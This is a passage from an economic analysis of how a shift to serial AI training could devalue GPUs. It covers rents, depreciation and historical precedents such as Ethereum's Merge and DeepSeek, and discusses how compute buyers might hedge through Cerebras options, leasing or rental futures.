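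After a default, the chip would stay on the market. A new owner who bought it for $11,500 would, like the old one, rent it out as long as the rent exceeded the running cost. Bankruptcies would therefore have little direct effect on the rent, though they would determine who bore the loss. They would have more effect on the borrowers' ability to build anything else and on resale prices, since lenders might have to sell many chips at once. The loan agreements of CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale forbid them to sell their GPU servers in the ordinary course of business, so these owners could not sell early.

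Orders for new GPUs would also fall. This would partly help existing owners, because fewer new chips would compete with theirs. But chips already on order would keep arriving for a while, and NVIDIA could cut its prices to win back buyers. Cheaper new GPUs would lower the value of old ones, since nobody pays more for a used chip than for a new one that does the same work at the same running cost.

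### Rents in 2026

Older GPUs held their rental value well in 2026. Epoch AI estimated that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% between the start of the year and May. Rents in October and November were roughly as follows:

| Chip | Price per hour | What the price measures |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | $1.35 to $1.38 | One marketplace's list price, 8 October |
| H100 | $2.74 | Index of actual transactions, mid-October |
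| H100 | $3.53 | Median advertised price, mid-October |
| H200 | $3.62 | One marketplace's list price, 8 October |
| B200 | $9.52 | Implied rental price, 28 November |
| B300 | $10.85 | Implied rental price, 28 November |

The list prices come from *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026), which lists the H100 at $2.73, almost exactly the transaction price. The last two rows come from *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026), which also reports that H100 and H200 rents rose that week. Comparisons between rows are only approximate because advertised rents can be well above what customers pay, as the two H100 prices show.

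The A100, from 2020, has about a third of the H100's top arithmetic speed and about 60% of its memory bandwidth, and it rents for half as much. That price would make sense if people now use the A100 mostly to run models, where memory bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic. People would still use GPUs to run models after a serial shift, so older GPUs may lose less value than the newest chips, which companies are more likely to be using for training.

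Resale prices are much harder to establish. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) describes the market for used AI chips as thin, with prices that swing between shortages and gluts. Owners seldom move a rack of GPUs once it has power and cooling, and loans may keep some from selling at all. Rents are the better guide to value for now, though a buyer would also consider how long they will last. After a serial shift, the few chips sold might fetch very low prices, even while most owners still earned a reasonable income from the chips they kept.

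### How many years a GPU lasts

Companies spread the reported cost of a chip over its expected life, which is called depreciation. If a company pays $30,000 for a chip and expects it to last six years, it reports a cost of $5,000 a year. If it expects three years, it reports $10,000 a year. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, thinks the large technology companies assume lives that are too long. He estimates that they will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer.

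The chips last well. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) notes that the big cloud providers retired NVIDIA's K80 after about seven years, the V100 after eight and the P100 after nine, all while the chips still worked. Operators of one American research cluster replaced 0.36% of its A100s and 0.82% of its H100s a year. The 9% figure often cited in this debate comes from a training run at Meta and counts interruptions, most of which a restart can fix, not replacements. Companies typically depreciate GPUs over six years, and pessimists argue for three.

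Rents are better evidence of a chip's useful life than failure rates, because a chip can keep working after it stops being useful. Duprey (2026) argues in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* that what customers still pay for older chips weakens Burry's case. Rajgopal is more cautious, because a chip that still earns money may not have earned enough to justify its price. Zeoli adds that a GPU earns most of its income early, while companies spread its cost evenly in their accounts. In the example, the H100 earns about $15,700 after running costs in the first of its four remaining years and $6,300 in the last.

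A serial shift might not show up in companies' accounts for some time. Under American rules, a company must write down equipment when the undiscounted cash it expects the equipment to generate falls below book value. The example H100 has a book value of $20,000. If rents fell by 30%, the company would still expect about $25,600 from it over four years and would write off nothing, although the chip had lost 40% of its economic value. If rents fell by 51%, the expected cash would be about $13,700, and the company would have to write the chip down to what it could sell it for. In practice, companies apply this test to groups of equipment, which makes a write-down less likely if some of the equipment in the group is still earning well.

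For most owners, ordinary ageing is a bigger source of uncertainty than serial training. Suppose the probability of a serial regime is 25%, the top of Gwern's range, spread evenly over ten years, and that the shift would cut rents by 30%. The chance of a shift in any one year is 2.5%, and a shift late in the chip's life affects only the last of its income, so the expected loss on the example H100 is about $730, or 2% of its value. If rents fell by 30% a year instead of 20% because newer chips improved faster, the H100 would lose 17% of its value. The expected loss from a serial shift is larger for an owner who expects it to come much earlier or cut rents much more, and it doesn't reflect the fact that the shift would hit every GPU owner at the same time.

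### The chips, NVIDIA and the data centre

NVIDIA could suffer more than the owners of its chips, because its income comes from selling new chips. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power and, in line with recent growth, customers will want a total of 260 next year. They buy 160 more. If a serial shift cuts the total they want by 30%, to 182, they buy only 82, about half as many. The effect is larger when growth is slower. If customers had wanted a total of 160, the same 30% cut would reduce their purchases from 60 to 12, a fall of 80%.

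NVIDIA's sales would recover once demand began growing again from its lower level, and it could also sell more of its low-latency chips and CPUs. But its share price depends on sales many years ahead, so investors would react long before rents changed, as they did to DeepSeek's success in January 2025. A fall in NVIDIA's shares is therefore poor evidence about the value of GPUs already running.

Land, grid connections, substations and long-distance fibre would keep most of their value in a serial regime because any chip can use them, and wafer-scale chips need power and space too. Buildings and cooling are somewhat less flexible. Rajgopal notes that even a new generation of ordinary AI chips may need new buildings, power and cooling. The fast network that links GPUs would lose the most value, since its main purpose is to let many chips work on one training run.

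GPUs make up half the cost of the $100 billion data centre in Gwern's example. If they lost 40% of their value and everything else lost 10%, the owner would lose $25 billion. If the GPUs lost 67% instead, the owner would lose $38.5 billion.

If GPU rents fell far enough, the owner of a site with plenty of power could also replace its oldest chips with newer ones that earn more from the same electricity. Where power is scarce, an old GPU therefore has to earn more than its running cost to stay in use, because it has to earn at least as much as the chip that could replace it. Serial training would probably take up little of the space, so most of the power would still go to chips that run models.

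## Past changes of algorithm and what they did to hardware demand

AI training has never turned serial, so there is no real example for checking estimates of how much value GPUs would lose if it did. There are three partial precedents: neural network researchers moved from CPUs to GPUs in 2012 and 2013, the cryptocurrency Ethereum stopped using GPUs in 2022, and in January 2025 investors briefly decided that a cheaper way to train AI would leave too many chips.

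### From CPU clusters to GPUs

The largest neural network experiment of its day ran on CPUs. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) describes training a network with a billion connections for three days on 1,000 machines at Google, with 16,000 CPU cores in total. The network learned from 10 million unlabeled images from YouTube videos, and one of its artificial neurons came to respond to human faces. Each copy of the network took up 169 machines, and Google ran five copies in parallel on different parts of the data.

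Google had good reasons to use CPUs. It already owned huge numbers of them, and in 2012 its engineers found that a CPU cluster could train a modest speech-recognition network in less than a tenth of the time one GPU needed. A single GPU then had too little memory for a billion connections, and linking many GPUs was difficult because copying a gigabyte of weights over an ordinary network took at least eight seconds, while a GPU could process an image in milliseconds.

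A year later Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, repeated the result on three machines, each with four GTX 680s, GPUs that NVIDIA sold for playing video games. The Stanford group, working with an NVIDIA researcher, solved the communication problem with InfiniBand, a type of network used in supercomputers, which could carry the same gigabyte in about a seventh of a second. They also changed the neural network to suit the GPU. In Google's design, each neuron took input from its own small patch of the image, and the resulting irregular calculations ran at less than a third of the GPU's top speed. Coates and colleagues grouped the neurons into blocks that shared a patch, which turned the work into ordinary matrix multiplication and made it run two to three times as fast.

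With 16 machines and 64 GPUs, they trained a network with 11 billion weights in about three days. It was no better at recognising faces than their smaller network, so the benefit at first was lower cost rather than better AI. The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear* (2013) put the cost of Google's system at about $1 million and the GPU system at about $20,000. The second figure is probably for the three-machine version, because 64 cards at their launch price of $499 would have cost about $32,000, not including servers.

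A 50-fold saving removed the reason to train large networks on CPUs, but sales at Intel's data-centre division show that it did not reduce demand for server CPUs.

| Period | Revenue | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $10.7 billion | +6% |
| 2014 | $14.4 billion | +18% |
| 2019 | $23.5 billion | +2% |
| Fourth quarter of 2022 | $4.3 billion | −27% |
| Fourth quarter of 2023 | $4.0 billion | about −9% |
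| Second quarter of 2026 | $6.3 billion | +59% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $7.3 billion | +78% |

The figures for 2012 and 2019 come from Intel's own results, and the 2014 figure comes from AIwire's *Intel Reports Record Revenues on Cloud Burst* (2015). Intel has since redrawn the division's boundaries, so comparisons over long periods are approximate, but revenue more than doubled in the seven years after 2012, growing about 12% a year. Prices held up as well, with unit sales rising 15% and revenue 18% in 2014. Intel (2020) credited cloud companies for its growth in late 2019, and the same companies were buying GPUs for AI.

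The change did not hurt demand for CPUs, because neural networks had been a negligible part of their market. The $1 million cost of Google's system was about 0.01% of what data-centre customers spent with Intel in 2012. Google's machines were also ordinary servers, which the company could use for search, email or other work after the experiment.

Sales did fall later. The Next Platform reports that Intel shipped 16% fewer server CPUs in 2022 than in 2021, at prices 5% lower on average. Much of the fall came before ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022 and set off the rush for GPUs, which companies might have paid for by cutting their spending on CPUs. A year later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel posts mixed financial report, demonstrates growth but 2023 revenues are down*, Intel blamed a smaller market for server CPUs, competition from AMD and customers using up chips they had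 already bought. The smaller market may partly reflect a shift of budgets to GPUs, but we can't tell from these figures whether it was that or an ordinary slump.

In 2026 AI became a reason to buy CPUs again, because agents run most of their tools on them. Intel (2026) reported 59% growth in its data-centre business for the second quarter. Growth reached 78% in the third quarter, the strongest in 15 years, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). Martin (2026) reports in *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand* that Intel could have sold more if it had been able to make more. An executive at one of Intel's partners told Martin that autonomous agents are creating a need for one CPU per GPU, though the executive's own business customers are not yet building such data centres. AMD's data-centre revenue rose by 97% to $8.5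 billion in the same quarter. That total includes GPUs, but Kovar (2026) reports in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* that server sales to both cloud companies and other businesses more than doubled, and that AMD's chief executive named agents as a big reason.

This revival did not help anyone who bought CPUs in 2012, because those chips were far too old to benefit. It does show that a type of chip can lose one use in AI and gain another. The lasting loss from the move to GPUs was Intel's, because it missed out on growth that went elsewhere. NVIDIA's data-centre revenue is now about 15 times Intel's.

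### The end of Ethereum mining

Before September 2022, Ethereum relied on miners, people whose computers competed around the clock to add the next block of transactions to its records. To win, a miner had to find a number that a scrambling formula turned into an acceptable result, and the only way to find one was to keep guessing. Each guess is called a hash. Guesses don't depend on each other, so mining was about as parallel as a computation can be, and GPUs were good at it.

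Bitcoin works in a similar way, but its miners abandoned GPUs years earlier for chips that can only compute Bitcoin's formula. Ethereum's designers chose a formula that made such specialised chips less attractive. As *Close to the metal* explains, each guess required the miner to fetch data from random places in memory, and specialised chips were not much faster at this than a good GPU. Ethereum mining therefore stayed on GPUs and at times accounted for up to 35% of worldwide consumer demand for them.

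On 15 September 2022 Ethereum switched to proof of stake, a change known as the Merge. Under proof of stake, people who have deposited some of the currency take turns adding blocks, and nobody needs to guess. Ethereum's demand for GPUs ended within minutes and did not move to another chip.

Some of the machines went on to mine other currencies. *Cryptocurrencies on the road to sustainability* reports that Ethereum Classic and EthereumPoW, two offshoots that still used mining, took in a quarter of Ethereum's computing power in the first days and still had a fifth after a month. By March 2023, according to *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (2023), the remaining mined currencies had gained 116 trillion hashes per second since the start of September 2022, at least 12% of Ethereum's former total. The two sources count different currencies, so their figures can't be compared exactly,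 but they suggest that more miners stopped mining over time.

If 116 trillion hashes per second is 12% of the total, the other 88% is about 850 trillion. An RTX 3080, a popular gaming card of the time, could compute about 100 million hashes per second, so the idled hardware was equivalent to about 8.5 million of those cards. The actual number of GPUs is uncertain because many miners had slower cards and some had specialised chips.

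Other currencies paid too little to absorb the machines. Miners had been earning $22.1 million a day from Ethereum and could earn only about $0.5 million a day from Ethereum Classic. If even a tenth of Ethereum's old machines had shared that money, each would have earned less than a quarter of its former income, often not enough to cover the electricity. Some private miners continued at a loss, explaining in online forums that they were betting on a rise in the currency's price, heating their homes with the machines, or mining out of conviction.

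### What happened to GPU prices

GPU prices fell a long way in 2022, but most of the fall came before the Merge. In 2021 the RTX 3080, with a list price of $699, often resold for more than twice that. By the summer of 2022 it was selling for about its list price, and after the Merge it fell further, but by less. NVIDIA's sales of gaming chips fell similarly, from $3.6 billion in the quarter that ended in early May 2022 to $2.0 billion in the next quarter and $1.6 billion in the quarter that included the Merge. About three quarters of that decline had happened by the end of July.

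The fall in cryptocurrency prices explains a large part of this. Ether, Ethereum's currency, peaked at about $4,800 in November 2021 and was worth about $1,600 just before the Merge. Miners received a fairly steady amount of ether each day, so the $22.1 million a day they were earning at the end would have been about $66 million at the peak price. By this rough calculation, the lower price of ether cut mining income by two thirds before the Merge eliminated the rest.

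Falling ether prices and the Merge affected the GPU market differently. A miner who already owns a card will keep it running as long as it earns more than its electricity costs, so falling prices mostly stopped people from buying more cards. The Merge made existing cards useless for their main purpose and pushed them onto the second-hand market. Ethereum's developers had planned the Merge for years, and miners had little reason to pay a high price in June for a card that could mine ether only until September. Some of the decline before the Merge was therefore due to people expecting it, though nobody can say exactly how much. Factories were also catching up after pandemic shortages, and gamers were buying less.

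The episode therefore cannot give a reliable estimate of how strongly GPU prices respond to a loss of demand, but it does show that a heavily used chip can lose half its resale value in less than a year. Chipmakers were affected too. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* notes that as late as mid-2022, commentators were predicting a bleak future for GPU manufacturers, whose shares had reached their lowest prices of the year.

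### The miners that turned to AI

Those predictions turned out badly because ChatGPT arrived about eleven weeks after the Merge. In principle, the idle GPUs could have served the AI boom. Two large mining companies, Hut 8 and HIVE, said they would use theirs for AI and other demanding computation, while also expanding Bitcoin mining with specialised chips. Both reported major losses. Falling cryptocurrency prices would have hurt them anyway, so the losses do not prove that the move to AI failed, but the move did not rescue the companies quickly.

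CoreWeave, the most successful of the miners that changed business, began mining Ethereum in 2017. It started renting out GPUs years before the Merge, and it grew mainly by buying new data-centre chips rather than by reusing old mining cards. An RTX 3080 has 10 gigabytes of memory, an eighth of an H100's, and miners had no need for fast links between cards, so their GPU warehouses were poorly suited to training large models. Their experience of running thousands of GPUs carried over better, as did their sites and power supplies.

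Owners of specialised Ethereum chips had fewer choices than GPU owners, because their chips could mine only closely related currencies. This supports the view that programmable chips keep more of their value when an algorithm changes. But being programmable did not guarantee GPU owners a good price. The price also depended on demand, and in late 2022 nobody needed millions more gaming cards.

### DeepSeek and the Jevons paradox

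DeepSeek released R1, its reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. The following Monday, 27 January, NVIDIA lost roughly $600 billion in market value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company.

The usual explanation was that DeepSeek had trained a very good model with far less computation than American companies seemed to need. If other companies could do the same, they would need fewer chips, and NVIDIA would sell fewer. One analyst quoted by Fortune thought DeepSeek's success called into question the huge resources companies had devoted to AI.

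This reasoning assumes that the amount of AI people want is fixed. Economists' standard counterexample is coal. In *The Coal Question* (1865), William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain's coal consumption had risen even though better steam engines needed less coal for the same work. Cheaper steam power had made it worthwhile to use engines in many more places. Economists now use the term "Jevons paradox" for cases where using a resource more efficiently increases its total use.

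Whether it occurs depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose a new method cuts the computation for each task to 1/k of what it was, and the price of the task falls in proportion. If the elasticity of demand for tasks is ε, people will want k^ε times as many tasks, each needing 1/k as much computation. The total computation therefore changes by a factor of

k^ε / k = k^(ε − 1)

For a tenfold improvement in efficiency, k is 10.

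| Elasticity of demand for AI tasks | Number of tasks | Total computation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 68% less |
| 1 | 10 times as many | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as many | 3.2 times as much |

Use of AI went up in all three cases, but demand for chips rises only if ε is above 1, meaning that use grows by a larger factor than cost falls. So higher use alone is not enough to reassure NVIDIA's investors.

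Liu thought most commentators had the economics wrong, but made an exception for the bank Morgan Stanley. Liu reposted a note that circulated under the bank's name, without being able to confirm that it was genuine. The note made the Jevons argument that lower costs would lead to more use, and said that companies had not changed their plans to install GPUs. It also mentioned a claim by NVIDIA that algorithms had become more than 1,000 times as efficient over the previous decade. That is about a doubling every year, so a tenfold gain like the one people attributed to DeepSeek would amount to a little over three years of normal progress. NVIDIA's sales had grown enormously during that decade, which supports the Jevons argument better than any single event could.

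Liu did not claim to know why the shares fell. Traders may have been copying each other, and there were other reasons to doubt NVIDIA's future profits, such as competition from Google's TPUs and the possibility of stricter export controls. Investors as a group may therefore not have believed the argument about needing fewer chips.

### NVIDIA's revenue after DeepSeek

NVIDIA's financial year ended on 26 January 2025, the day before the fall. Its revenue in that final quarter was $39.3 billion, 78% more than a year earlier. In the quarter that ended in October 2025 it was $57 billion. On 17 November 2026 NVIDIA announced quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres, as Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That was nearly three times its revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2025.

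The people who expected DeepSeek's methods to reduce spending on chips were wrong, at least over this period. The figures also fit the Jevons argument, but they do not show that cheaper training caused the growth, because nobody knows what NVIDIA would have earned if R1 had never appeared. Its revenue was already growing fast and might have grown even faster without the gain in efficiency.

Several other changes in those two years would have raised demand at any level of efficiency. Models improved, programming agents became a large business, and AI companies raced to build data centres before their competitors did. R1 was cheap to train, but it writes long chains of reasoning before it answers, so each question takes more computation than it would with an ordinary chatbot. An increase in chip sales caused by longer answers is not an example of the Jevons paradox, which requires people to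 use more of something because its price has fallen.

Alternatively, DeepSeek may have made little difference either way. According to the note attributed to Morgan Stanley, many of the techniques behind R1 had been public for at least six months, and the largest AI companies were already using similar ones. In that case, the efficiency gains were part of a trend that chip buyers had already allowed for, and the growth in revenue after January 2025 is weak evidence of how they would respond to a real surprise. A proper test would compare customers' use of AI services before and after a price cut, with the quality of the model unchanged.

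### Which of these a serial shift would resemble

DeepSeek changed the amount of computation a given model required, but not the kind, so any additional demand went to the same chips. That is why the Jevons paradox could help NVIDIA. A serial training method might also make AI cheaper or better, but the additional training would run on other machines. Demand for GPUs would rise only indirectly, if customers wanted to run the new models much more.

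A serial shift would be closer to the move from CPUs to GPUs, because the same task would move to another kind of chip. But training neural networks accounted for only about 0.01% of the server CPU market in 2012, while final training runs for the leading models account for perhaps 3% to 8% of AI computing today, and those developers' research as a whole for 25% to 33%. Intel's healthy sales after 2012 are therefore weak evidence that GPU prices would hold up.

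Fast serial chips are also expensive and scarce, whereas Coates and colleagues could buy GPUs that NVIDIA already mass-produced for gamers. These cost $499 each, so a university could afford enough to match Google. Companies that couldn't get serial chips would keep training with GPUs for a while, which would soften the fall in GPU demand. They would also have a strong incentive to adapt the new method to the chips they owned, as the Stanford group did when it rearranged Google's network to suit a GPU. With hundreds of billions of dollars already invested in GPUs, even a partly successful parallel version would be very valuable.

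For the owner of a cluster built only for training, the shift could feel more like the end of Ethereum mining. The chips would still work, but their main use would disappear, and many other owners would be looking for new customers at the same time. At its height, mining accounted for about the same share of consumer GPU demand as the leading developers' research does of AI computing. But cluster owners would have better alternatives than the miners did. The best-known currency left for Ethereum's miners paid out, in total, about 2% of what they had been earning. Running models for customers already takes about half of the computing at a company like OpenAI, and in 2026 it paid well enough for Anthropic to rent a former training site. A serial shift would therefore probably do less damage than the Merge, unless so many training clusters switched to this work at once that there wasn't enough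 for all of them.

GPU owners would probably get less warning than Ethereum miners did. Ethereum's developers published their plans years in advance, and GPU buyers could follow each delay. A serial training method would more likely begin as an unpublished experiment inside one AI company, which would have a strong incentive to order fast chips before others found out.

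## How a buyer of compute can hedge

In *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*, Gwern suggests that a company putting $100 billion or more into GPU data centres should spend at least $100 million on protection against a shift to serial training. The company would buy options from Cerebras, which would give it the right to buy future Cerebras machines on agreed terms. It would use the options to get fast chips if training turned serial, and otherwise let them lapse.

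In a more aggressive version, the company also buys some machines now, and its researchers try to make serial training work. If they succeed, the company exercises its options and starts negotiating to buy Cerebras. If a competitor succeeds first, the company can still use the fast chips it owns to train a serial model, though more slowly than the leader, and then run that model on its existing GPUs. Gwern considered other suppliers unsuitable because Groq's chips did not train models and a new company would take too long to develop a chip as large as Cerebras's.

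### What an option is worth

Suppose a serial run needs $2 billion of fast chips, and there is a 5% chance that the company will ever need them. Buying the chips now costs $2 billion whether or not they are needed, and they age while unused. An option to buy them later might cost $100 million, with the $2 billion due only if the company needs the chips. The expected cost is then $100 million + 5% × $2 billion = $200 million. Options suit unlikely but expensive events because most of the cost is due only if the event happens.

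A hedge is worth up to

p × L

where p is the probability of the event and L is the loss the hedge would avoid, after paying for the chips. If being without fast chips would cost the company $12 billion, L is $10 billion and the option is worth up to 0.05 × $10 billion = $0.5 billion. At $100 million it would be a bargain. A company that the loss might bankrupt could reasonably pay more than p × L, as homeowners do for fire insurance.

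At a probability of 25%, the top of Gwern's range, spending the $100 million would be worthwhile if it avoided a loss of at least $400 million. But an option expires, and Gwern's range has no date. If the 25% is spread evenly over ten years, a three-year option covers only about 7.5%. The option also pays off only if the new method suits the supplier's chips. Current wafers seem to be much faster than GPUs only when each training step involves very few tokens. If half of the plausible serial methods were like that, the probability that the option pays off would fall below 4%.

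### Late deliveries and competing claims

An option is worth less if the chips arrive late, because the leader will already have taken customers. Suppose the avoidable loss shrinks evenly to nothing over three years. With a delay of d years and a probability q that the supplier delivers at all, the hedge is worth up to

p × q × L × (1 − d/3)

With L at $10 billion, the results are as follows.

| Probability of needing the chips | Prompt, certain delivery | 18 months late | 18 months late, with a 50% chance of delivery |
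|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $2.5 billion | $1.25 billion | $625 million |
| 5% | $500 million | $250 million | $125 million |
| 1% | $100 million | $50 million | $25 million |

At 5%, the $100 million option is worth slightly more than it costs, even in the worst of these cases. At 1%, it would cost four times what it was worth.

The supplier's ability to deliver serial chips is a serious concern because every customer would want them at the same time. An insurer that sells earthquake cover in only one city has the same problem, since a single earthquake could bring more claims than it can pay.

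Cerebras already has a $26 billion backlog of orders, about 27 times the revenue it expects for 2026. Much of the backlog belongs to OpenAI, and Wheatley infers that other customers don't have to wait as long. Their wait could grow quickly if training turned serial, and Cerebras could not raise production on its own, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes its wafers.

The contract could reserve a place in the production queue or set a penalty for late delivery. A penalty is useful only if the supplier can pay it, and Cerebras still loses money. The right to take over machines that are already running would be more reliable.

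### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI already holds something close to the option that Gwern described. According to Futurum's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*, it has to buy 750 megawatts of capacity from Cerebras and may expand this to 2 gigawatts by 2030. Claw Times reports that 250 megawatts will be delivered each year from 2026 to 2028. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) valued the deal at more than $10 billion in January, and Cerebras's prospectus valued it at more than $20 billion in May.

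OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion at 6% interest, but Cerebras does not have to pay the interest if it repays the loan in computing capacity. In return for its commitments, OpenAI received warrants to buy up to 33.4 million Cerebras shares at a set price. At the closing price of $105.36 on 4 December 2026, that many shares would be worth $3.5 billion, before subtracting what OpenAI has to pay for them.

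This capacity should give OpenAI more than enough systems to attempt a serial run. If each system draws about 25 kilowatts, which is a rough assumption, 750 megawatts could power about 30,000 systems. A model the size of Llama-405B, with 32 bytes stored per weight during training, would fill about 300 wafers, or 1% of the total. Nobody has shown that 300 linked wafers could train such a model quickly.

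Bloomberg reports that OpenAI signed the contract to get faster responses when running models, and Futurum describes the capacity as being for inference, the industry's term for running a trained model. Hedging against serial training was not the purpose, and the contract would serve as a hedge only if it also let OpenAI train on the machines. The two companies have agreed to design future models and hardware together, which might make it easier to adapt the machines for training.

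### How the Cerebras bet turned out

When Gwern wrote in August 2024, Cerebras's last valuation was apparently about $4 billion. Gwern thought that might already be too much for a company looking for a hedge, though perhaps not for wealthy investors who had never considered a serial regime. Cerebras went public in May 2026, selling 30 million shares at $185 each. The Information valued the company at $56 billion at that price, counting all outstanding stock options, grants and warrants. The later values in this table scale that figure by the share price.

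| Date | Share price | Approximate value of Cerebras |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Not yet listed | $4 billion |
| Public offering, May 2026 | $185 | $56 billion |
| Peak, 14 May 2026 | $386.34 | $117 billion |
| 30 November 2026 | About $100 | $30 billion |
| 4 December 2026 | $105.36 | $32 billion |

On 30 November, Cerebras's shares were about 46% below the offer price (Inquisitr, *Cerebras shares jump more than 19% on multiyear AI inference deal*, 2026). They jumped the next day, when NVIDIA and Cerebras announced an agreement to build joint systems. They then fell by almost 18% in one day, after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was nearly 20% below its target for the quarter (Prior, *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras And Nvidia Partnership Boost*, 2026).

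Investors who bought at the $4 billion valuation have still made a large profit, though less than eightfold because Cerebras has since issued many new shares. Those who bought at the offer price have lost 43%.

The profit came from demand for fast answers, not from serial training. Cerebras delivered its first systems in 2020 and its second generation in 2022, but its founders admit in their prospectus letter that they "struggled to find a home". A few customers in supercomputing and the life sciences saw a use for the systems. Demand took off only after ChatGPT, once many people were using AI and would pay for quick responses.

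Cerebras's sales are shifting from hardware to cloud services. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, revenue from cloud and other services grew by 265% to $141.9 million, while hardware sales fell from $96.8 million to $68.9 million. The Microsoft contract that Cerebras announced in November is also for running models in the cloud, and should start to bring in revenue in early 2027. Total third-quarter revenue was $210.8 million under standard accounting rules. Core revenue, which leaves out certain accounting items, rose by 70% to $230.9 million. OpenAI provided 34% of third-quarter revenue.

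Generating answers is also serial work, but it happens after training, and companies can do it on Cerebras's wafers and still train on GPUs. The rise in Cerebras's value therefore does not confirm the serial forecast.

The higher valuation has also made Cerebras shares a more expensive hedge. In the earlier example, serial training cost the owner of a $100 billion data centre $25 billion. If Cerebras shares rose tenfold in that event, the owner would need about $2.8 billion of them to cover the loss. When Cerebras was valued at $4 billion, a tenfold rise would have taken it to $40 billion, a value it has since exceeded. A tenfold rise from today's value would take it to $320 billion.

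Owning Cerebras shares also would not guarantee access to its chips. After the public offering, holders of a special class of stock with 20 votes per share had about 99.2% of the votes, so a buyer of ordinary shares on the market could not force Cerebras to deliver its machines to that buyer first.

### Other ways to hedge

If AI training shifted toward serial computation, the company's GPUs would earn less, and its models could fall behind those of a competitor with faster chips. An option on fast chips mainly protects the company against falling behind, while most other hedges protect the money it has invested.

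| Hedge | Loss it covers | Loss it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Leasing GPUs instead of buying them | The fall in their value after the lease ends | Rent due before then, and falling behind |
| Shorter depreciation | A sudden write-down in the accounts | The lost income itself |
| Buildings and power that accept any chip | The cost of converting the site | The fall in the value of the GPUs |
| Orders spread over several chip types | Dependence on one supplier | A fall in demand for all parallel chips |
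| Research on serial methods | Being taken by surprise | Lower GPU rents, unless the research finds a parallel method |
| Shares in makers of fast chips | Part of the financial loss | Access to the chips |
| Contracts on GPU rental prices | Lower rental income | Falling behind, and losses after the contract ends |

Leasing limits how long a company has to pay for chips it no longer wants. The H100 in the earlier example has four years left and a rent that starts at $2.74 an hour and falls by 20% a year. Suppose a shift toward serial computation cuts rents by a further 30% after the first year. The owner would lose about $11,200 of income over the remaining three years. A company that had leased the chip for two years, at the rents expected when it signed, would overpay by about $4,600 in the second year and could then stop renting.

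Leasing passes the rest of the loss to the chip's owner, who will charge for the risk if they foresee it. Short leases also expose the company to rising rents, which has been the more common problem in 2026.

Shorter depreciation makes a later fall in the chips' value less of a shock to investors, though it does not bring in any money. It could also change what the company buys, if managers then ordered only chips they expected to pay for themselves within three years.

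Adaptable buildings could save as much as an option on fast chips. In Gwern's example, everything apart from the GPUs costs $50 billion. If a flexible design reduced the loss on that part after a serial shift from 30% to 10%, it would save $10 billion. With a 5% chance of such a shift, it would be worth paying up to $500 million more for the design, or 1% of the $50 billion. The design would also be useful when an ordinary new generation of chips needed different power or cooling, so the buyer would not have to justify the whole expense by the serial risk alone.

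Buying TPUs or Trainium chips alongside GPUs would give little protection against a shift to serial computation, because all of them are built for parallel work and their prices would probably fall together. To hedge, the buyer would have to order some low-latency chips as well. One per cent of a $50 billion chip budget is $500 million, which is enough for the company's engineers to learn how to use them. One reason to own a few machines, and not just options, is that software for unusual chips takes a long time to write and, as the *MeshRT* tests showed, makes a large difference to their performance.

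Research on serial methods makes an option more valuable by helping the company judge when to use it. It can also help protect the value of the company's GPUs. If researchers found a way to run a promising serial method in parallel, as Apple researchers did for some recurrent networks, the company could use the method on the chips it already owned. Small experiments need few chips, so the company could start this research before buying any special hardware. The main weakness of this hedge is that a competitor may discover a better method and keep it secret.

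A buyer could also hedge with put options on NVIDIA shares. A put option gives its holder the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share price falls. If investors expected GPU sales to collapse, these puts could pay out long before GPU rents changed. But NVIDIA has licensed Groq's technology and works with Cerebras, so its shares might fall much less than GPU rents, or even rise.

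### Contracts on GPU rental prices

A futures contract on GPU rents would protect an owner's income most directly. The two sides agree on a price for a future date and later settle the difference between that price and a published index. GPU owners could sell futures to protect themselves against falling rents, and AI companies that rent GPUs could buy them in case rents rise.

Suppose the owner of the H100 sells futures on next year's 7,000 hours at $2.19 an hour, which already allows for the expected 20% fall. If a serial shift lowers the rent to $1.53, the futures pay the owner 66 cents an hour, or about $4,600. That offsets the unexpected part of that year's loss. If the rent ends up above $2.19, the owner pays the buyer of the futures but earns more from the chip.

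Several exchanges tried to start this market in 2026. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) announced futures on H100 and B200 rental prices, based on indices from the data company Silicon Data. Trading was to begin on 5 October if regulators allowed it. The law firm Willkie (2026) lists two other plans from May, one by Intercontinental Exchange with Ornn and one by Architect Financial Technologies.

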